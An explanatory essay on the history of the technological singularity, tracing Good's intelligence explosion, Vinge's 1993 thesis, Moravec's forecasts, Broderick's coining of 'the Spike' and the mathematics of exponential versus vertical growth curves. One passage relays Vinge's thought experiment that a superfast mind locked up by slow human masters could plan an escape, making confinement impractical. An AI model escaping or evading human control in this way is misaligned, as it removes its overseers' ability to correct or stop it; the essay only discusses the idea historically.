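# Damien Broderick's "Spike" and Vernor Vinge's "Singularity": two names for runaway technological change

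## The idea before Broderick renamed it: Good, Moravec and Vinge

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, and change then becomes too fast for anyone living beforehand to forecast what follows. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the event that name and set out the case for it in a 1993 paper. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, called the same event the Spike, after the shape of a graph.

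Broderick (1944–2025) wrote novels, criticism and popular science, took a doctorate in literary studies and held a research fellowship at the University of Melbourne. His book *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* came out in Australia in 1997, and Tor/Forge published a revised American edition, *The Spike: How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*, in 2001. He later described it as the first book-length treatment of Vinge's idea, and he did not claim the idea as his own. In the *Locus* interview *Damien Broderick* (2005), he recalled that the "Vingean Singularity" had struck him as a great science-fiction device that was probably also true, and that he had gathered an enormous amount of material from the Web to write about it. The novelist Norman Spinrad, in a 2001 review that Broderick forwarded to a mailing list, agreed that the book's central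 device came from Vinge, "with generous acknowledgment". By then the idea was some forty years old, and the people who had shaped it did not all mean the same thing by it.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

Ulam (1958) used the word "singularity" in roughly this sense in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician, who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

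That one sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam, a fellow mathematician and a friend of 25 years, put quotation marks around the remark just before it but not around this one, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. The earlier remark is about the standing of mathematics and von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose all interest in abstract science. Nothing in the passage is about intelligent machines. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann had been amazingly accurate about the Second World War but wrong to expect another calamity almost immediately after it.

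In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) lists Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He also lists a first version, from 1959, of the mechanism that the British mathematician I. J. Good later made famous. The version usually quoted is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

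Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human engineer, and Good inferred that it could design even better machines. Those machines could design better ones, and so on. He called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought that it would "unquestionably" leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded, in his most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

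Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. A machine that merely equals a competent engineer does not meet it, and Good offers no argument about what such a machine would do. The speed of the explosion depends on how much each generation of machine improves on the last and how long each round of design and construction takes, and Good specifies neither. If one grants the definition, the argument does establish that once a machine meets it, people are no longer the best available designers of machines.

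Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error does not refute his argument, which concerns what would happen if such a machine were built.

Most of the 1965 paper concerns how a brain might work and what a machine would need to match it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In the excerpts on organism.earth, he reasons that computers might gain a millionfold speed advantage over the brain in their basic pulses but would probably still have to do an enormous number of things in parallel. He opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he regarded it as a necessity before he regarded it as a danger. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he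 declined to predict how, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He expected the intelligence explosion to transform society in an "unimaginable" way. Good thus suggested in 1965 that forecasting fails at this point, but only in passing.

### Vinge's thesis of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted both von Neumann and Good. Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought Good had correctly described the runaway process but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind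 Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good had considered only machines. Vinge listed four ways to get past human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
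- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes, so that if one failed, the others would remain open. But the routes are less independent than this suggests, because all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, as Vinge himself noted. He also based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within the next thirty.

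Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain. The majority agreed with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who put hardware parity ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be ten orders of magnitude.

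Steady doubling reduces the practical difference between those positions. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in about fifteen years and a gap of ten in about fifty. A ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain therefore moves the date by only thirty-five years. This is probably why people who trusted the hardware trend could accept so much ignorance about the brain. The arithmetic holds only while the doubling continues, and Vinge thought it might stop if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with some very powerful computers but none that would ever become aware.

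Vinge used an analogy with evolution to describe what would follow a success. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, where the trials take place in the world itself. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that could run such trials much faster still would have roughly the advantage over humans that humans have over other animals. It could also work on creating the next intelligence, on an even shorter time scale, which is the loop Good described. The comparison with evolution adds a reason to expect that loop to run fast, though Vinge acknowledged that it is an analogy.

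Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it was like a human mind but faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a week of the masters' time gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape, which is why Vinge thought it impractical to confine such a mind. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would still not arrive at a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about only the weak form.

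Vinge expected "intelligence amplification", his term for making people cleverer through networks and interfaces, to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

### What Broderick took from Good and Moravec

Broderick follows Vinge closely. He used a line from Vinge's 1993 paper as the epigraph to his first chapter, and *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) retells a talk that Vinge gave to a computing society in San Diego in February 1995. One exchange concerned the physicist Roger Penrose's view that consciousness depends on physics that nobody yet understands and that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. Vinge replied that if neurons exploit some physical trick, engineers can learn it too, perhaps decades later. He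 thought the real question was what people would build five months after the first machine of human ability, or what the machine itself would build.

Broderick himself argues that once a human-level machine takes charge of its own development, with its speed and storage doubling every eighteen months or faster, a superhuman machine will follow very quickly by historical standards. The reasoning is Good's, but in these pages Broderick credits Vinge and does not mention Good. He almost certainly knew the source, since Vinge's paper quotes Good's definition and the sentences that follow it.

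Good, however, starts with a machine that already surpasses every human designer, while Broderick starts with one that is only our equal and at first surpasses us because its hardware keeps doubling in speed. Doubling the speed of a human-level mind produces what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would require the machine to redesign itself, not just run faster, and Broderick asserts this step in his sentence without arguing for it.

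Broderick came closer to an argument when he quoted Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who expected one programmer and a network of computers to set off runaway technological change. Clemmensen defined intelligence, "very (!) narrowly" by his own account, as whatever enables an entity to design and build better computer hardware and software. This made machine design the whole of intelligence, whereas Good had treated it as one intellectual activity among many. On Clemmensen's definition, a person with good enough tools could start the runaway without a machine of general intelligence. Broderick discussed the scenario at length but called Clemmensen's deadline of May 2006 preposterous. He also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who called the idea "wishful thinking" because computers had been joining the Internet for years without a conspicuous takeoff.

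In his essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000), Broderick called self-improving AI the "classic" route and used Good's term, the ultraintelligent machine, again without naming him. He took his timetable from Moravec, who forecast universal robots (general-purpose machines for ordinary work) by 2010 and humanlike competence in cheap computers around 2039. Broderick added that Moravec thought a singularity of Vinge's kind was likely within fifty years.

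Moravec was useful to Broderick because he turned a philosophical question into a measurable one. He estimated how much computing a brain does, extended the curve of computing power per dollar, and read off the year in which the two meet. According to an archived reference article, *Technological singularity*, Moravec proposed in a 1998 book that this curve ran back through older kinds of computer to a time before the integrated circuit. If so, the trend has already outlasted several technologies, which makes it more likely to outlast the present one. But the method predicts only when the hardware will be ready. In the *Locus* interview Broderick conceded that everything "assumes we'll have adequate software", and the curve can't be used to predict when that will arrive. Moravec also gave Broderick ideas about what might come afterwards. An August 1997 *Review of "The Spike"* counted Moravec's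 description of "Exes", humanity's posthuman successors, among the highlights of the first edition.

The dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Moravec's ten to forty years was for hardware as powerful as a brain, while his 2039 was for humanlike ability at a low price. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 was for intelligence beyond the human. In his opening chapter, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces, Broderick expected a singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030, and put the steepest part of the curve somewhere between 2030 and 2100. He was more cautious than Vinge but far bolder than official forecasters. He described a 1996 United States Air Force study in which more than two hundred participants produced 3,300 pages on the world of 2025, and complained that none of its six scenarios included a truly discontinuous technology.

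These were forecasts of their time, and Moravec's universal robots had not arrived by 2010. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, but people still direct that work and no system meets Good's definition.

In the 2000 essay, Broderick counted seven routes to the Spike, and AI was only one of them. Growing computer power might lead to human-level AI and then to superintelligence, or it might be used to augment human brains directly. Combined with advances in neuroscience, it might also allow uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. The Internet might let small groups pool their intelligence. Work on microscopic machines might lead to nanotechnology, which would assemble goods from individual molecules, and so to household boxes that make almost anything. Genetics might lengthen lives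 and eventually produce enhanced people. Finally, someone might deliberately try to bring about a singularity.

Several of these match Vinge's four, but nanotechnology is hard to reconcile with his thesis. Vinge had written that without superhuman intelligence there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and a world where people no cleverer than before own boxes that can make anything sounds much like that glut. By including nanotechnology as a route, Broderick moved partway back towards the broad acceleration that Ulam and von Neumann had discussed. He did not hold this position consistently, and five years later he told *Locus* that he put computers ahead of biotechnology and that history "goes discontinuous" once ordinary people can afford a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain.

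## Why Broderick chose "the Spike"

In late November 1996, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would let humans overcome their biological limits, were discussing how to introduce newcomers to Vinge's idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that a snappy name helps an idea spread. Broderick (1996) replied on 1 December, in the thread *Extropian Form Letter*, that he was about halfway through a book called *The Spike*. He wrote that he still used Vinge's term a lot but believed his own was shorter and easier to grasp for anyone who was not a physicist or a mathematician. He did not mention a graph. He and his publisher hoped for a huge readership, and he thought the new word might catch on with the book.

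Broderick was still thinking of his audience in May 1998, when he objected in *Spike or Swell* (Broderick, 1998) that Dan Clemmensen was using "spike" for an almost instantaneous change. Broderick had meant it only as a "media-memorable synonym" for Vinge's term. In his view, the key postulate was that exponential change creates a wall or horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate.

Broderick gave the visual reason the same year in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a symposium for which Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea. He explained that technology's exponential curve resembles a spike on a graph of progress against time. He gives both reasons in the opening chapter of the 2001 edition, as ValoreBooks reproduces it. There he calls Vinge's phrase "something of a mouthful" and says he prefers "Spike" because that is what the thing looks like on a graph,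 which he includes.

In *That swell spike* (February 2001), Broderick recalled sketching several technological curves that stayed fairly flat for thousands of years and began to rise steeply only a few hundred years, or even a few decades, ago. The spike metaphor occurred to him then, as it apparently had to others before him.

A year later a list member asked him why he didn't just say "the singularity" like everyone else. Broderick (2002), in *Singularity/Spike/whatever*, answered with three reasons that he dated to 1996:

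- People remember and repeat short words more easily, and "spike" has one syllable against five.
- "Singularity" conveys nothing directly except to "math/physics nerds".
- "Spike" is graphically direct, though it still needs some explaining.

Broderick regretted that the choice might seem disrespectful to Vinge. He also doubted his own first reason, since people say "microwave oven" when they could say "radar oven". In 2005 he told Locus that "Singularity" had seemed "kind of clunky", while "Spike" was concise and visually interesting, "with an edgier feel".

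These accounts are broadly consistent. Broderick probably wanted a short, plain word for general readers, and he took this one from the graph. At least one reviewer understood the image. Tor Publishing Group quotes *Artbyte Magazine*, which traced the title to the "simple visual image" of a line jutting upward.

It is harder to tell whether anyone used the image before Broderick. Clemmensen (1997), writing in the thread *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, recalled that list members had argued in 1996 over whether change would come as a "spike" in the graph of the rate of change or as a broader "swell". He said Broderick had turned that discussion into the core of the book. In May 1998 Clemmensen again recalled the two words together, and Sandberg (1998), another regular on the list, asked whether the original thread had not come before the book. These are recollections, and neither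 man gave an example of "spike" from before December 1996, when Broderick presented it to the same list as his own neologism. It therefore remains unclear whether Broderick took the word from the list or introduced it there.

### How the picture works

In his opening chapter, Broderick explains the curve through repeated doubling. A quantity that doubles every period grows about a thousandfold in ten periods, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes no longer than going from one to two. The last doubling always supplies half the total height, so the early steps are too small to see on ordinary graph paper, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On logarithmic paper, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so every doubling rises by the same distance and the curve becomes a straight line.

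His worked example is the largest known prime number (a number divisible only by itself and one). In the 2001 book excerpts, Broderick follows the record from a 79-digit prime, which an early computer found in 1951, to one of 378,632 digits in September 1996. A prime of 909,525 digits followed in January 1998, and by June 1999 the record had passed two million digits. The table shows where these points fall on two charts, each 20 cm tall.

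| Date | Digits in the record prime | Height on ordinary paper | Height on logarithmic paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 79 | under 0.001 cm | 6.0 cm |
| September 1996 | 378,632 | 3.8 cm | 17.7 cm |
| January 1998 | 909,525 | 9.1 cm | 18.9 cm |
| June 1999 | about 2,000,000 | 20 cm | 20 cm |

On an ordinary graph, four-fifths of the climb takes place in the last three of 48 years, but Broderick describes the same history plotted on a logarithmic scale as "a remarkably straight line".

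The line is less straight than he suggests. The number of digits doubled about every four years, or slightly faster, from 1951 to 1996, and about every fourteen months from 1996 to 1999, so the logarithmic line becomes roughly three times as steep at the end. Broderick himself explains that the records after 1996 came from the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which spreads the work over volunteers' computers. The later points therefore depend on how many volunteers joined as well as how fast their machines were. That weakens his conclusion that the primes show Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, to be "holding up impressively well".

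How explosive the growth looks depends as much on what is measured as on the choice of paper. Counted in digits, the record little more than doubled between January 1998 and June 1999. Broderick preferred an equally correct measure, the size of the number itself, which doubled every eleven seconds on average over the same sixteen months.

It bothered Broderick's audiences that a spike on a graph usually comes down again. When Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed this out in March 2002, Broderick called it the term's "principal drawback". He used the question to introduce S-curves. A single technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as it nears its limits, but a successor may already be climbing by then, and a line drawn across the whole series keeps rising. Vinge had said much the same in his 1995 talk in San Diego, where he described successful technologies as a "superposition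 of saturating curves". The overall line rises only as long as successors keep appearing, and its past shape does not guarantee another one. Broderick answered "Who can say" when asked whether the line would ever come down.

### A swell from close up

Max More, a philosopher who headed the Extropy Institute, expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". In *The non-existence of posthumans*, More (2001) called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic", depending on the definition. He was disagreeing with another list member, who had asserted that posthumans, people altered so far that they no longer count as human, could not by definition exist until the singularity. More thought people might become posthuman at some stage of the swell, with no single event to mark the change.

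Broderick replied that this was a matter of perspective, and that what people now experience as a powerful swell is a dramatic spike on a scale of thousands of years. The arithmetic supports him. If some measure of technology grows by 3% a year, it multiplies about nineteenfold in a century (1.03^100 ≈ 19.2). A hundred years before the chart ends, the line is therefore at about 5% of its final height. On a 5,000-year chart drawn 50 cm wide, that century takes up the last centimetre, so the line stays near the bottom of the page for 49 cm and then rises steeply. If the same 50 cm cover only the last 20 years, the line starts at 55% of its final height and climbs gently, in an almost straight line.

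Growing at 3% a year for 5,000 years would multiply a quantity by a 65-digit number, and nothing real has grown that much. But the early growth rate makes little difference to the picture, because if the quantity never shrank, everything before the last century has to fit under the 5% line.

But steady percentage growth looks like a spike on any chart that covers enough time, wherever the chart stops, so the spike is no evidence that the present is special. With growth of 3% a year, a chart drawn in 1500 would have shown a spike in the fifteenth century, and one drawn in 2500 would show it in the twenty-fifth. Broderick came close to this point in 1998, when he wrote that the Spike, like all horizons, "will recede as we approach it". That remark is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the curve would shoot upward sometime between 2030 and 2100. The curve can single out a date only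 if the growth rate itself rises, and whether it could rise fast enough to make the curve vertical is a separate question.

In the *Locus* interview, Broderick measured change against a human lifetime, a yardstick that does not depend on the width of the paper. He said technology had been accelerating exponentially for 50,000 years, but the changes were only now becoming perceptible within a single lifetime. Constant growth of 3% a year would bring the same eightfold increase in every seventy-year lifetime, in the Stone Age as much as today. If people notice change in proportion to what they already have, the percentage growth rate must also have risen to produce the contrast he describes.

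Over the very long run it surely has, but the recent record is less clear. In August 2025, More returned to the subject in "The Non-Singular Singularity", an essay in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader commented that productivity in the United States grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020, or about 2.1% a year and then about 1.7%. Someone replying conceded that recent decades do little to support the idea of a smooth exponential, and added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. One country's productivity is a crude measure of technology, but a 5,000-year chart would hide such a slowdown altogether, because both periods would fall within the same near-vertical line.

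Broderick mostly agreed with More about what the event would be like. He recalled Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which the intelligences of the solar system vanish overnight, and said he was agnostic about whether a singularity must have that shape. He did not know what delays "the balkiness of the world" would impose on each round of improvement, and he hoped the Spike would feel from the inside like "a powerful swell we can surf". He disagreed only about the graph, predicting that the change would probably look like a spike on any chart covering more than a century. This is a stronger prediction than it seems, because growth of 3% a year looks like a hill on a 100-year chart, with half of the rise in the last 22 years. At 20% a year, 95% of the height would come in the last 16 years, which most people would call a spike.

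### Older curves and Broderick's doubts

Broderick credited two science-fiction writers who had thought along these lines decades earlier. Robert Heinlein published an article called "Where To?" in the magazine *Galaxy* in February 1952. According to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, Heinlein compared 1952 with 1900 to predict 2000, and relied on a "curve of human achievement". The curve would have climbed much less smoothly if it had started in 1870, because the telephone, the practical electric lamp and the motor car all arrived in the quarter-century before 1900.

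Heinlein had described a prediction horizon even earlier, without a graph. Broderick (2002), in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*, posted a letter in which Heinlein foresaw either a disastrous atomic war or a peace in which progress would accelerate so much that "only short range predictions" could be accurate. Heinlein wrote this 47 years before Vinge's paper, and the passage does not mention superhuman intelligence.

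Broderick used the other writer, G. Harry Stine, mainly as a warning. In "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" (1961), Stine extended a series of trend curves and accused his fellow writers of timidity for not believing them. Broderick (1997) retells the results in *STINE*, a passage from the first edition of the book. According to the curves, vehicles would reach near-infinite speeds by 1982, and one person would control as much energy as the entire sun generates by 1981. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, listed more of the forecasts, including that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan nevertheless found many of the key ideas behind the singularity in the article, and recommended it especially to people who like to attach dates to their predictions. When Broderick asked Stine about the article in 1996, Stine answered only that science fiction was still too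 conservative.

Broderick called the curves "totally bogus", because each joined four or five different historical trajectories as if they were one. Athletes break records every year, he wrote, but it does not follow that somebody will one day run a mile in under a tenth of a second. He then asked whether the Spike might be a similar mirage and answered "Perhaps not", arguing that plenty of present trends will not stop before they have changed the world. That answer is weak, since Stine could have said the same. Good's argument provides a better one, which is that better computers help to design their successors in a way that faster vehicles do not. This probably helps explain why Stine's curve for the number of circuits in computers has proved the most accurate. He was wrong to think that machines might match the brain by 1970, but as Sullivan noted, he did foresee the exponential growth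 of computer power.

In the 2001 edition Broderick was equally suspicious of his own material. Extending a curve into the future, he wrote, is "nothing but guesswork and faith". Exponential curves might be artifacts, an arbitrary shape fitted to data points that usually represent "quite distinct things". He wondered why computer power per dollar should fall so neatly on such a curve if the points are independent, and offered the "somewhat squelching answer" that an exponential is the next easiest curve to try after a straight line. This explains why forecasters use exponentials, but not why the fit is good. Broderick's remark about the chip industry is more helpful on that point. Commercial pressure leads companies to pay for research into many possible breakthroughs at once, so somebody is likely to find the next step if there is one.

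He also scored the claims on a joking scale of "bogosity", on which well-established science such as evolution rates zero, cold fusion about nine and the flat Earth ten. He provisionally gave a five to the supposed curve of scientific progress towards superhuman intelligence, the same score he gave parapsychology and the near-term prospects of nanotechnology.

Broderick had too many doubts about the curve to rest the whole idea on it. Later in the same pages he asks why runaway change should count as a singularity, and answers that it does partly because it is "a spike on the graph of technological progress" and partly because of its "transforming impact" on the whole of human reality. The record primes climbed about as steeply as anything in the book but left almost everyone's life unchanged.

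## What Vinge meant by "singularity", and whether the curve goes vertical

Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, as he explained to Broderick in 1996. Broderick included the explanation in his book and posted it to the Extropians list in *What is the singularity?* (2001). Vinge had meant "a place where a model of physical reality fails". He also liked that in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, nobody can know what lies inside or close to many singularities. He called his own version "really quite limited" and added, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes." A vertical asymptote here would be a date that the curve approaches as it rises without limit.

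Broderick's readers could easily miss that remark, because he had just described a singularity as a point "where infinities enter an equation". Mathematicians use the word more broadly. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because it grows without limit there. The function |x| also has one at zero, the corner of its V-shaped graph, where it has no single slope but nothing becomes infinite. Vinge had the broader sense in mind. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost" and where nothing need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly.

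### Vinge's replies of 1998

Vinge gave his longest defence of the word in the symposium that Hanson organised. Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim for long, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Broderick, More and Yudkowsky. Vinge answered each of them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Hanson had also invited Good and Moravec, but neither contributed.

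In his answers, Vinge reduced the idea to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim includes a rate of growth. He told Broderick that the wall, or prediction horizon, was part of what he had wanted to convey, and compared it to a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

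Vinge also separately told the physicist Gregory Benford, Broderick and Peter McCluskey that nothing had to become infinite. McCluskey wanted a different name for the idea, and Vinge conceded to him that the "greatest weakness" of "singularity" was probably that it implies something is going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people were conflating under the word "singularity". Verticality means that technology advances extremely fast, superintelligence means that someone creates minds superior to human ones, and unpredictability means that nobody can know beforehand what follows. Vinge told Bostrom that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of the term and credited Bostrom with first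 noting the three main groups.

As Vinge explained it, "singularity" stresses unpredictability, while Broderick's "Spike" names a shape and stresses verticality. Neither word refers to superintelligence, although both men usually treated superintelligence as the cause of everything else. Someone who knew only the word "Spike" might reasonably apply it to anything that grows fast, including the largest known prime numbers, while someone who knew only "singularity" might look for an infinity, find none and dismiss the idea. Sandberg thought that critics had ignored the technological singularity as "unphysical" because they mistook it for a mathematical one.

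Vinge was less firm about unpredictability than his reputation suggests. Hanson objected that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for people who might otherwise think seriously about what comes afterwards. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" in reply. He still leaned towards the strong claim by intuition, but he was more confident of a mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable. He sketched a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine, whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but had extraordinarily good "intuition" underneath. The mild claim is much easier to defend but less striking, because few people would expect to foresee what far cleverer minds would invent.

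### Broderick's asymptote

In a 1998 message, Broderick called the Spike a synonym for Vinge's singularity. He made a horizon the key claim and doubted that the rupture would come "literally overnight, or even within a year", though he asked who could know in advance. In his 2000 essay, *Tearing Toward the Spike*, he wrote that enthusiasts like himself were taking the idea "much farther than Vinge", because they did expect an asymptote in the rate of change. If he meant this literally, the Spike is a stronger claim than Vinge's about the shape of the curve.

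Oddly, Vinge expected a more sudden transition than Broderick did, even though he saw no need for an asymptote. In the symposium he said that he thought the transition would be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

The 1998 and 2000 statements also conflict mathematically. Broderick's 1998 horizon recedes as people approach it, which is how an exponential curve behaves, whereas a vertical asymptote has a fixed date that gets closer every year.

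To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let x be the level of technology, starting at 1. If it grows by a steady 5% a year, then dx/dt = 0.05x, and x multiplies by about 2.7 in 20 years. The curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical. If better technology also raises the growth rate, from 5% a year at level 1 to 10% at level 2 and 20% at level 4, then dx/dt = 0.05x², and the solution is x = 20/(20 − t), where t is years since the start.

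| Year | Steady growth of 5% | Growth rate that rises with the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no limit |

The two curves are fairly close for the first ten years. One day before year 20, the faster one has reached about 7,300, and it passes every higher value within that last day.

Broderick's chain of S-curves can produce either exponential growth or a vertical asymptote. Suppose that each technology doubles capability before it levels off and the next one takes over. If every stage takes ten years, capability reaches 2, 4 and 8 after 10, 20 and 30 years, which is exponential growth of about 7.2% a year. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, the stages end at years 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, never passing year 20 because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. Infinitely many doublings fit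 in before that date, so the curve becomes vertical there, and the end of every stage falls exactly on the faster curve in the table. Linked S-curves therefore don't favour an asymptote over an exponential unless one also says how quickly the stages shorten.

One possible explanation for the differences in what Broderick wrote is that he changed his mind between 1998 and 2000. If so, he must have changed it back quickly, because in February 2001 he told More that he was agnostic about a sudden break. In the book passage he posted that July, he follows the words "much farther than Vinge" directly with the prediction that humanity will become transhuman and then posthuman, and he does not mention an asymptote.

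Broderick may instead have had different parts of the curve in mind. A curve with an asymptote rises gently for most of its length, so someone living decades before the date could correctly say that nothing will happen overnight for a long time. That stops being true near the end, where the curve rises more in a day than in all the years before. Broderick could therefore expect an asymptote and still rule out an overnight rupture only if something stopped the curve short.

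The phrase "asymptote in the rate of change" is imprecise, because a rate can become infinite for an instant while the level stays finite, as on a curve that bends until it points straight up and then stops. Broderick most probably used "asymptote" to mean a curve too steep to follow, without making these distinctions.

Broderick's book contains a careful version of that idea. He quotes Clemmensen's forecast that progress will cross a threshold, after which the equivalent of many more thresholds will follow in rapid succession and the curve will change "from an exponential to a hyper-exponential". Clemmensen said that this was not a mathematical singularity, but that progress would be so fast that there would be "no effective difference". If Broderick meant the same, the Spike and the singularity are the same event, and his claim to go farther than Vinge is more about emphasis than mathematics.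 But he made the claim in direct contrast to Vinge's remark about asymptotes, so he apparently believed that he disagreed with Vinge about something.

### What it takes to make a curve vertical

Moravec's 1999 notes, "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity", had already given equations for the vertical version, though Vinge did not necessarily expect the curve to go vertical. In Sandberg's account, Moravec let X stand for the world's knowledge and assumed that computer speed, V, grows exponentially with knowledge, so that V = e^X. If a fixed number of people work without help, knowledge grows at a constant rate and speed grows exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, so dX/dt = e^X. With the final date set at t = 0, the solution is V = −1/t, which has the same shape as the faster curve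 in the table.

Moravec decided that V = e^X was far too optimistic. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and several of them still led to a vertical line. The boundary is surprisingly fine:

- If dX/dt = X(1 + log X), the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It is enormously fast but never vertical.
- If dX/dt = X(1 + (log X)²), the curve becomes vertical after about 1.57 units of time.

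Nobody could measure the growth of knowledge well enough to tell those two equations apart. In a 2001 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for a formula of the first kind. He suggested that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for n users is n × log n. He thought the data might justify a double exponential, but he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

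Kurzweil's reason for stopping there is weaker than it looks, because an equation can be useful even if it doesn't hold all the way to infinity. Sandberg points out that the equations of gravity also contain singularities, which only show where the theory stops applying. He adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. On this view, an asymptote marks a date by which the model must have failed. That makes it a singularity in Vinge's sense, even though nothing becomes infinite.

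Several researchers fitted world population to a curve that becomes vertical at a fixed date, and they reported a good fit. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues has the date in its title, "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026" (cited in Sandberg 2013, *Models of Technological Singularity*). Population stopped following such curves around 1970, more than half a century before that date. The curve correctly described a long acceleration but did not predict how it would end.

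Benford had raised this possibility at the symposium with what he called a "resistive term", an addition to the equation that is negligible at first and slows growth later. Subtracting 0.00005x³ from the faster equation above has that effect. The new curve stays close to the old one until year 19, reaches 500 about five weeks after year 20 and levels off at 1,000. It would look like a spike on a chart, although it has no vertical asymptote.

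Vinge also described a case in which there is no spike. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum possible effectiveness of software increases only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in computer hardware makes what computers can do grow only linearly. Vinge offered this as an explanation analysts might give in 2050 for why the singularity had never come, without claiming it was true.

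*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, gives a stricter condition for vertical growth. Moravec's equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because people or machines have to design and build a new system before it can help with the next one. The essay calls the length of a round the "generation time". If that length is fixed, growth cannot become vertical however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

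If gains in the table's faster equation feed back only once a year, the level at year 20 is about 9.6 instead of unlimited. But the delay soon makes little practical difference. The level passes 2,000 in year 25 and two billion in year 27, which supports Clemmensen's view that people living through a hyper-exponential would hardly care whether it was a true singularity.

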